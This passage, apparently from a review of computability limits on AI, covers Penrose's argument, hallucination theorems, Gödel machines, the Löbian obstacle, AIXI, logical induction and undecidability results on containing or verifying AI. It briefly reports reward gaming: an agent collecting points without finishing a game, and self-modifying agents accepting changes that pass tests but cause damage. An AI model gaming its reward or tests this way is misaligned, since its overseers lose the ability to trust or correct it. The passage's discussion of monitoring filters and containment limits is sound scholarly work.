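Chalmers found this argument much harder to answer, but eventually concluded that its flaw is the assumption that we know we are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even for a being that is not a machine. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G", where believing means being unshakeably certain. If I believed G, I would know that I believed it, but I would also believe what G states, that I do not believe it, so I would be inconsistent. I am certain that I am consistent, so I am certain that I do not believe G. But that is what G states, so I do believe it, and I am inconsistent after all. This reasoning does not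 involve computation, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence that people are not computers.

Penrose replied that the argument needs trust only in statements of one kind, that a particular computation never halts. Chalmers's sentence G is not of this kind, so the contradiction does not arise. Penrose describes an imaginary being that asserts a statement of this kind exactly when it is true. This being can trust its own assertions without contradicting itself, which answers Chalmers's objection that self-trust is always contradictory. But Penrose defines the being as one that no computer could imitate, so the example is no evidence that people are like it.

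Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* finds that the restricted argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or add assumptions that a believer in mechanism need not accept. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature it calls pathological.

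In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. If the mind is a sound machine, the Gödel sentence of that machine is true, but no person could prove it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, proves this either-or statement in a formal system with the notions of truth and provability that Penrose's argument requires. The proof does not establish which alternative holds, and people's performance on halting questions does not favour the first. Nobody has determined whether Antihydra, a six-line program, halts, and the people who study it rely on the same methods of simulation, estimation and proof that they build into their programs.

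### Infallibility and intelligence

Working mathematicians do not behave much like sound formal systems. In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe published it in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake only in 1890. Until then, mathematicians who accepted the proof had no obvious way to tell it from a correct one. Penrose distinguishes such correctable errors from what mathematicians perceive as unassailably true, but McDermott found this notion too vague to support Penrose's argument.

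Turing had suggested a way out in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*), but that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine may display if it doesn't claim to be infallible. If we judge people by their best work and allow them mistakes, we should judge machines the same way.

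McCarthy likewise held people and machines to the same standard, replying to arguments from undecidability that people cannot guarantee to solve arbitrary problems in undecidable domains either. He extended this reply to intractable problems. People often solve instances of NP-complete problems much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, but they cannot solve all instances quickly. In his view, AI needs algorithms as capable as people, and success seems to depend on properties of particular problems that nobody has identified precisely.

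In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, McCarthy (1995) added that Penrose uses kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denies to machines. Penrose reasons about theories in general, whereas his imagined machine works inside one theory. He also prefers the simplest explanation of a phenomenon, although new evidence could overturn it. McCarthy thought that mathematicians had accepted the axiom of choice, a much-debated axiom of set theory, through this kind of provisional reasoning. A program can reason in both ways, because it can store sentences about theories just as it stores sentences about airports, and default logic formalises provisional conclusions.

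McCarthy also gave the example of a robot that concludes "I don't know Mike's telephone number, and I can't work it out." The robot has concluded that a sentence does not follow from its beliefs. This implies that its beliefs are consistent, since everything follows from inconsistent ones, but Gödel's second theorem prevents the robot from fully proving that they are. McCarthy's solution was to let it conclude that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. A person who says "I don't know" presumably also assumes, without noticing, that their beliefs are consistent.

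### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan prove a more careful result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They do not claim that people can outdo every machine. Their theorem is that an AI system can have at most two of these three properties:

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | On every question, the system either answers correctly or abstains. |
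| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate. |
| Human-level | Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too. |

A partial decider also meets the accuracy condition. The basic version of the proof puts the AI system A inside a contrary program, which runs forever if A answers that the program always stops, and stops otherwise. That answer would be wrong, so A, like any partial decider, cannot give it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops. A cannot give this correct answer, so it is not human-level.

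This version assumes that A always finishes and never uses random numbers. The full proof needs neither assumption. Instead of running A, its program takes as input what is supposed to be a complete record of a run of A and checks it line by line. The full proof also reaches the stronger conclusion that an accurate randomised system has no chance of giving the right answer.

The theorem depends on trust. Without it, a person can prove only that if A is accurate, the program stops, and A can prove that too. Trust adds the premise that A is accurate. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, people may hold this premise for any reason, including a long series of successful tests, and they may be mistaken. If the premise rests on tests, a proof that uses it is no more certain than the tests. The result is most convincing for a simple theorem prover that people have shown mathematically to be sound,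 and least convincing for a large language model that has just made no mistakes so far.

The theorem also does not separate people from machines. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate can follow the same reasoning and give the right answer, and a person can be in A's position. Suppose a device asks Alice whether it will ever stop, runs forever if she answers "yes" within a minute, and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot answer "yes", but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the device will stop. By the same definition, Alice is not human-level. She is at a disadvantage because her answer changes the fact she is asked about.

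One version of the theorem applies even to decidable problems. For any time limit T, there is a program that consults the halting checker A about itself and halts if A answers "it does not halt within T steps". If A gave this answer early, the program would halt before the limit and make the answer false. A must therefore output "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. Yet anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps. If T is a trillion, A needs nearly a trillion steps to reach the same conclusion. Limits on memory and time make the general halting problem decidable, but they do not remove this effect.

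Another version of the theorem lets a randomised system make some errors, but the probability that it answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program really halts. If such a system always finishes, it always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. The accuracy condition applies to every program, so the theorem does not cover a system that occasionally makes a confident mistake. This condition is much stricter than calibration in the everyday sense. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, even if the forecast for a particular day is badly wrong.

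Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that questions about a system's own answers may become less artificial as systems become more general.

### Neural networks as algorithms

A neural network on a computer consists of stored numbers and a program that multiplies, adds and compares them. As Rapaport notes, people could write the algorithms for neural networks and machine learning as Turing machine programs, although nobody would want to. A network can therefore take the decider's place in the contrary program, and the halting proof applies to it unchanged. Training turns the network into a different program, but the proof applies to that program too.

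Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this does not let them solve the halting problem. Suppose a randomised program always stops and answers each halting question correctly with probability above one half. An ordinary program could then follow every possible sequence of random choices, add up the probabilities for each answer and output the more probable one. That program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

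Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that neural networks could in theory compute more than Turing machines if their connection strengths were arbitrary real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single connection could store the answers to all halting questions, one per digit. But somebody would have to know the answers to set the connection, and the network would have to read the digits with perfect precision, whereas actual networks store each number in a few bytes or less.

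### What Turing-completeness means for transformers

Researchers often describe transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine, some transformer carries out the same computation. Turing-completeness sets a minimum for what a type of system can do, but does not mean that the system can do more than a Turing machine.

A single pass through a transformer is not Turing-complete. The network has a fixed number of layers, so the length of the input determines how much work it does, and every pass ends. But a language model writes one token at a time and reads its earlier output before writing the next, so the text can serve as a Turing machine's tape. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete if they can take any number of steps and calculate with unlimited precision.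 The proof also assumes that the attention mechanism, which selects the earlier positions that matter for the next step, picks out only the best matches instead of blending all of them.

No actual model meets these assumptions. Each model can process only a limited length of text, and its numbers have limited precision, so by itself it is a closed machine with finitely many states. External storage removes the restriction on length. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM, could simulate a universal Turing machine when given an external memory to read and write, without changing its connection strengths.

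The halting problem applies to any Turing-complete model. Such a model can do anything a program can, including run forever, and no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the model will finish its answer.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or have no basis. Several papers use computability theory to prove that this is unavoidable. Karpowicz (2025) surveys them in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues (2024) define the true answers as the outputs of some computable function and count any departure from them as a hallucination. They prove that no model can learn all such functions.

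The central construction resembles the halting proof. The models are in one list, which a program can generate, and all possible questions are in another. The "true" answer to question n is defined as something that differs from the answers of the first n models. Model 1 is therefore wrong about every question, and model 100 is wrong about every question from the hundredth onwards. A program can calculate these true answers, because it only has to run finitely many models on each question.

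The proof is correct, but it uses a truth constructed only to make the models wrong, whereas real facts about chemistry or geography do not depend on a list of models. It applies equally to a list of theorem provers with time limits, so it does not distinguish neural networks from symbolic systems. Its definition of hallucination covers any answer that differs from the constructed truth, including "I don't know".

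Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argue instead that a language model cannot detect all its own hallucinations, because a method that did so would solve the halting problem. As with termination tools, this rules out a detector that works in every case, but not one that catches most errors and outputs "unknown" for the rest.

Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply that hallucinations can be made statistically negligible, given enough training data of sufficient quality. This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. If questions arrive with fixed probabilities, very long ones must be rare, so there is some length that fewer than one in a million exceed. There are finitely many questions up to that length, and a large enough table could hold the right answer to each. A system with that table may be wrong about infinitely many longer questions and still err less than once in a million. This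 is Majumdar's distinction between worst-case and distributional standards. The table is far too large to build, however, so the argument shows only that computability does not rule out such a low error rate.

Learning from data has its own limits. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies of what it describes, must hallucinate at a rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model will invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it produces. This happens because birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer the ones it has hardly seen. A hand-written knowledge base also lacks facts that nobody entered, but it can report that an entry is missing.

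Karpowicz illustrates the choice with a question about how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It can report this information and state that the outcome is unknown, or it can invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%. The invented answer is more satisfying, and Karpowicz writes that training objectives and human preferences favour complete stories. If so, models answer such questions partly because of how people train them, and people could train them to abstain more often.

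### The argument from running time

*Hallucination Stations* (Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, 2025) makes a different argument, based on computational complexity. The work a transformer does to produce one token grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, N. Some tasks need more work than that, for example about N³ steps. A model given such a task cannot carry it out, and the paper concludes that its answer will be a hallucination. The model also cannot always check someone else's answer. Verifying that a delivery route is the shortest possible, for instance, may require comparing it with an enormous number of others.

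This argument concerns intractability, since all the tasks are decidable. The most direct response is that the limit applies to producing a single token, and a model can write thousands before it answers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time algorithms, under certain assumptions about its design and precision. Sikka and Sikka anticipated this response and answer that each step remains subject to the limit, and that models have far too few tokens for many tasks. Their answer is right for the longest calculations, but the limit then depends on the token budget rather than the type of network.

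A model can also write a program and have a computer run it, and Sikka and Sikka accept that combining a model with other components may overcome the limitation. A system that runs out of time does not have to give a false answer. A theorem prover, for example, outputs "unknown". People are even more short of time, because they calculate far more slowly than any of these systems.

### Guessing in symbolic systems

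People and neural networks therefore do not escape the limit, but unlike a sound theorem prover, they can answer without a proof. Such guesses can be right, so a system that guesses may do well on questions where a prover would output "unknown". In the termination experiment, GPT-5 classified most programs correctly but often could not justify its answers.

Symbolic systems can guess too. Cyc's default conclusions and some of PROTON's verdicts on termination are guesses, and any program could evaluate the formula behind the estimate that Antihydra never halts. Conversely, researchers made language models more cautious by recording "unknown" when the models' answers disagreed too much. Designers can choose how readily either type of system answers.

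In 1957, according to Lucas, the logician Hartley Rogers suggested a symbolic system that would adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms. If one of these led to a contradiction, the system would drop it and accept its negation. Lucas objected that the system might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence. The resulting theory would contain a falsehood but no contradiction, so the system would never detect the error.

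This is a real danger, but a machine answering halting questions can avoid it. The machine can assume that every program runs forever, run the program, and change its answer if the program stops, so every wrong guess is eventually corrected. Rapaport calls a device that may revise its output in this way a trial-and-error machine. Like the default reasoner that assumes Tweety can fly, it is eventually right, but nobody can tell in every case whether its current answer is final. Similarly, a mathematician who believes Goldbach's conjecture after centuries of failed attempts to refute it can't be sure that this belief is final.

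The remaining difference between the two kinds of system is the quality of their guesses. A trained network bases its guesses on regularities in an enormous amount of data, including many that nobody has written down. A hand-written system can guess well only where people have given it good default rules or estimates, and the history of expert systems and Cyc shows how much work these take to write. This is a strong practical reason to prefer networks for judgements that cannot wait for a proof, but it would be just as strong if first-order logic were decidable.

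## Machines that must prove things about programs and themselves

Some researchers have proposed that machines which rewrite their own code or build other machines should act only on what they have proved, because one mistake could affect every later version. Such a machine cannot guess when it lacks a proof, and it has to prove theorems about programs, including its own. The results of Turing, Rice and Gödel limit this kind of reasoning, so if undecidability rules out any form of symbolic AI, it should rule out this one.

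### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with a routine for dealing with the world, which can use any method, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward. The machine then works as follows:

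1. The searcher generates proofs, each together with a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof in step 2 therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, and Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in practice they also have to be true, because a machine with a consistent but false description of its surroundings could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

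The machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and comments that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often improve programs without proofs, by trying out changes. Schmidhuber has a better answer to the objection that, by Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements are provable. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime meets finitely many events. Some proofs are also easy. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest possible reward, and that the machine's initial method begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever.

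If the machine finds no proof, it keeps its old code, so undecidability makes it miss some improvements but does not make it accept a bad one. The search time is a much bigger problem. The searcher runs many proof-generating programs in turn and gives shorter ones more time. A program 100 bits long gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the total time, so finding a proof can take about 10³⁰ times as long as running the right program directly. Schmidhuber proves that this factor stays the same however hard the task is, but it is too large for any computer. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof for that replacement using the slow one.

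### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose that agent A acts only on proofs and is designing a faster agent B that uses the same axioms. A cannot work out all of B's actions in advance, and if A could, B would be of little use. A could try to argue that B's actions will be safe because B takes only actions it has proved safe, and whatever B proves is true. But B's axioms are also A's, so A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

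In 1955 Martin Löb proved that this is possible only in cases where it is unnecessary. His theorem applies to any theory T that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "not S" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S.
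3. If T does not prove S, then adding "not S" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
5. "Not S" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this limit to self-modifying AI and named the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent A is considering a successor B with the same axioms. A can prove "if B proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that A can already prove safe, so it cannot approve B in general. A could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger theory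 can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and the agents would lose reasoning power with every generation.

The same problem arises when a machine rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot even affirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound. This limit may affect one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples, a proof that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes. A faster searcher is useful because it finds rewrites sooner. To count the extra speed as a gain, the machine must expect those rewrites to be good, which seems to require trusting its own future proofs.

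Researchers have tried several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that it only helps the old one find proofs. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting part of the code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. Many standard logics of knowledge assume that an agent knows every theorem, draws the consequences of what it knows, and knows that it knows what it knows. These logics become inconsistent when combined with sentences that refer to themselves, and the paper proposes two alternatives that avoid this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, treated the problem as part of AI safety. Its *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent should reason about future versions of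 itself.

A more practical approach is to check each change as it is proposed. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes systems in which a person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with a proof. A small, trusted checker, called a gate, admits the change only if the proof is valid. In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and changes must preserve the result of whatever already worked. One proposal gave a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) would mean 2 × 3 × 4. The gate admitted it, and (+ 1 2) still gave 3. The gate rejected a proposal to double every numerical result because no valid proof for it exists.

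The gate checks one proof at a time, so it does not have to prove that all future proofs will be correct, a general statement that Löb's theorem makes unprovable. People still have to trust the gate itself for reasons from outside the system, such as its small size. The rule in the example keeps old programs working but does not establish that a change is an improvement, which the Gödel machine had to prove.

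### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's aim but replaced proof with testing, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another. The main obstacle here, more than undecidability, is that nobody has axioms from which even a perfect prover could derive how a language model will react to a new tool.

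The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a single coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. Variants without the archive or without self-modification did worse.

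The agent's language model stayed the same throughout, as did the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit their procedure for modifying themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide the search. All these systems can adopt useful changes that a Gödel machine would have to ignore, but they may also adopt a change that passes the tests and does damage elsewhere.

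### AIXI

Besides using proof, researchers can define an ideal agent by asking what an agent with unlimited computing power should do. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as an answer in 2000. Roughly, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It drops programs that contradict what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs.

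No program can compute AIXI's prediction exactly, because of the halting problem. Suppose a candidate program has reproduced the first nine observations and is still calculating the tenth. It counts towards AIXI's prediction if it eventually produces the right one, but it may run forever without doing so. Running all the candidates for longer gives better estimates of their total weight, but nobody can tell in general how much weight is still missing.

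Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and get as close as we like to the right one, though we may never know how close it is. The default reasoner that may eventually withdraw its belief that Tweety flies works on the same principle. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research, and they prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not.

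Leike and Hutter identify two problems. The first arises when two actions have exactly the same expected reward. Either would do, but a program that can only keep improving its estimates cannot establish that they are equal, and may switch between the actions forever. The second arises when AIXI plans for an endless future, because the usual definition of its expected reward counts only futures in which it survives forever. Leike and Hutter solve both problems by accepting any action that is close enough to the best one and by defining expected reward one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable but not computable.

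A neural network that tried to consider every possible program would face the same difficulty, so the result is not a reason to prefer learning to logic.

### Logical induction

AIXI is uncertain about its surroundings. A reasoner with limited time is also uncertain about mathematics, for instance about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the value of that digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities at each time step, while a separate program slowly lists theorems.

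"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time and decide what to buy and sell each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays limited. An algorithm that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit them.

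If the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 50 cents for every large n, a trader could sell one share in each claim. About one claim in ten is true, so the trader would receive 50 cents per share, pay out 10 cents on average, and gain 40 cents. Because no trader can profit like this forever, the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits better.

The algorithm combines all the traders into one firm:

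1. Each day, the firm adds another trader from an endless list of all of them. It limits how much each can lose and gives later traders less weight.
2. The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on.
3. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds one dollar. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm would too, so none can.

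A logical inductor's probabilities are guaranteed to converge to 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones, and to be consistent with one another in the limit. Long before that, the inductor learns patterns that a fast program can describe. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in some range, the inductor learns to assign high probability to outputs in that range before it could run the program on each input.

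A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as strong trust in its reasoning process. Löb's theorem does not forbid such trust, because the trust is probabilistic and does not require the inductor to prove that it is always right. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that other methods of estimating mathematical quantities might trust themselves in a similar way.

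The halting problem still limits how useful these guarantees can be, because nobody can work out, in every case, how long to wait before relying on a logical inductor. Suppose we could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its probability would always be above 99%, and likewise for every other level below 100%. To decide whether a sentence is provable, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, look for a day on which its probability was lower than it could be if the sentence were provable. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable sentence stays below some level short of 100%. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible.

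Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by going through possible price lists one by one and testing each against every relevant combination of truth values. Only one new trader joins each day, so a useful strategy far down the list may not join for an astronomical number of days. The algorithm also does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. Its existence proves that undecidability is compatible with sensible beliefs about unproved sentences, but an agent that has to act soon would need a much faster method.

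### Deciding whether a program is harmful

Other researchers have applied undecidability to the safety of AI systems of any design. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would harm people. Their proof uses this program:

```
haltharm(T, I):
    run program T on input I, cut off from the outside world
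    then harm people
```

T itself can do no damage, so haltharm harms people if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could always detect harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

This theorem is correct, but the paper's title claims more. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if a controller blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious controller that also blocks every program it cannot clear. Such a controller would be a partial decider, and it would stop some harmless programs.

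Their argument also assumes that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. But simulating a program does not require carrying out its instructions in the world. A web browser, for example, can run any JavaScript program, but that program cannot delete the user's files unless the browser has a security flaw.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted systems as too limited for problems such as epidemics and climate change. They also think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than a busy beaver, since its program would be far larger. However, it is harder to determine whether the six-state Turing machine Antihydra halts than to do so for many far longer programs, so size is a poor guide to difficulty.

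The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a more careful conclusion. Suppose a set of rules certified every safe program and no unsafe one. Haltharm is safe exactly if T never halts, so listing the certified programs would confirm every case in which T runs forever, and no algorithm can do that. Any rules that certify no unsafe program must therefore leave some safe programs uncertified. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, concluding from Gödel's and Turing's results that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. That does not follow for any particular model, just as most Python programs do what their programmers expect even though Python can express every computation.

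### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends these limits to alignment, meaning here that a system keeps to the safety constraints people have set. For a fixed system, the argument relies on Rice's theorem. For systems that modify themselves, he proves that no algorithm can determine for every system, before each change, whether a safety property will survive it, provided that the method of modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next change leaves safety as it was".

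He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. But suppose a program learns to calculate something new every day and passes every result through a fixed final step that replaces any number above 100 with 100. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet we can prove that it will never output more than 100. The theorem does not cover this program, because no change the program makes can raise its output above 100.

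Gumbau Mezquita would say that protecting the final step makes a system less general, since he defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction. His conclusion holds under that definition, but so does the consequence that people are not generally intelligent, because nobody can rewrite their own brain at will. He also argues that a supervisor able to verify such a system would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. That argument applies only to a supervisor that must work out the system's behaviour for itself. A gate like Amin's can be far simpler than the system it controls, because the system has to supply the proof. Gumbau Mezquita adds that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

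### Building systems for proof

The most direct reply to these arguments is that engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces infinitely many systems that are safe by construction, much as a programmer can write loops whose termination is easy to prove.

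Melo and colleagues' main example places a filter after an AI model. A judge, which is a program that always stops, examines the model's input and proposed output. If the judge approves, the system releases the output. Otherwise, it substitutes a default output that the judge accepts. The system therefore never produces an output that the judge rejects, however the model works. The filter works only if the model stops, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. An agent that runs a neural network in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps.

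Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system may still take far too long, and that no algorithm can verify arbitrary safety properties across all possible finite systems. The filter avoids both problems because nobody has to analyse the model. However, it needs a safe default for every situation. Refusing to answer a question may be safe, but every action available to a car about to crash may hurt someone.

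Melo and colleagues published the paper in 2025 under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. In the earlier version, they concede that forcing a system to halt makes its alignment decidable without making the system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Alfonseca and colleagues also set this difficulty aside by assuming that somebody has already written perfect rules against harm in a precise language.

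Nobody has written such rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A surgeon injures patients to help them, so a program could not apply the law without a definition of harm that weighs the injury against the benefit. Simpler goals can be specified wrongly too. If designers want an agent to finish a game but reward it for points, it may collect points without ever finishing. A theorem prover could correctly prove that this agent maximises its score, even though the agent does not do what its designers wanted.

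Even with a good definition, the prover would still depend on facts about the world. A verifier might prove that a car's software sends a braking signal within 50 milliseconds of its camera system reporting a pedestrian. To prove that the car never hits anyone, it would also need axioms about the camera, the brakes, the road and the pedestrian. No proof checker can establish that these are true, just as McCarthy's advice taker could not determine whether "at" was transitive. A neural network trained on human judgements could assess harm instead. The proof would then guarantee that every output passes the network's test, but the network's estimate of harm could still be wrong.

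## The forms in which symbolic methods have returned

A checker that accepts or rejects a neural network's output works best where someone can define exactly what it should accept. Mathematics comes closest to this, because precise rules determine whether a formal proof is valid. Since 2024, symbolic tools have helped neural networks more in mathematics than in any other field.

### Checking a proof and finding one

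A program can always decide whether a given text is a formal proof of a given statement, because it has the whole text and stops after checking the last line. Whether a statement has a proof at all is undecidable for first-order logic, because no program can always work out from the statement how long to search before giving up.

In a Lean proof, a person may state that two expressions give the same result when a computer evaluates them, without writing out the evaluation. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that no algorithm can decide this kind of equality in every case. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, uses a simpler test that sometimes misses an equality. The kernel then rejects a correct proof until someone spells out more steps, but it does not accept an incorrect one. Termination tools handle an undecidable problem in much the same way.

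The kernel also cannot determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people have to check that themselves. In the release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file lists the twelve main statements and the axioms that each proof uses. To check the translation, a reader has to compare those twelve statements with the originals instead of reading 249 pages of argument.

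### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, takes advantage of the difference between checking and finding. A language model proposes steps, a search program explores them, and Lean checks each one. A small example, much easier than the problems AlphaProof is for, is the statement that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards:

| Proposed step | Result in Lean | Still to prove |
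|---|---|---|
| Calculate n² + n. | error, because n has no value | n² + n is even |
| Use induction: prove it for 0, then prove that it passes from each number to the next. | accepted | 0² + 0 is even; if n² + n is even, so is (n + 1)² + (n + 1) |
| Calculate 0² + 0. | accepted | if n² + n is even, so is (n + 1)² + (n + 1) |
| Rewrite (n + 1)² + (n + 1) as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). | accepted | if n² + n is even, so is (n² + n) + 2(n + 1) |
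| Use the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. | accepted | nothing |

On a harder problem, Lean may accept many valid steps that don't help complete the proof. The network therefore also estimates how far each position is from a finished proof, and the program spends most of its time on the promising ones. Whenever Lean accepts a complete proof, the program uses it to train the network further.

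This training needs a huge number of problems, so DeepMind had a language model translate problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise on the resulting statements, and it tries to disprove each one as well as prove it.

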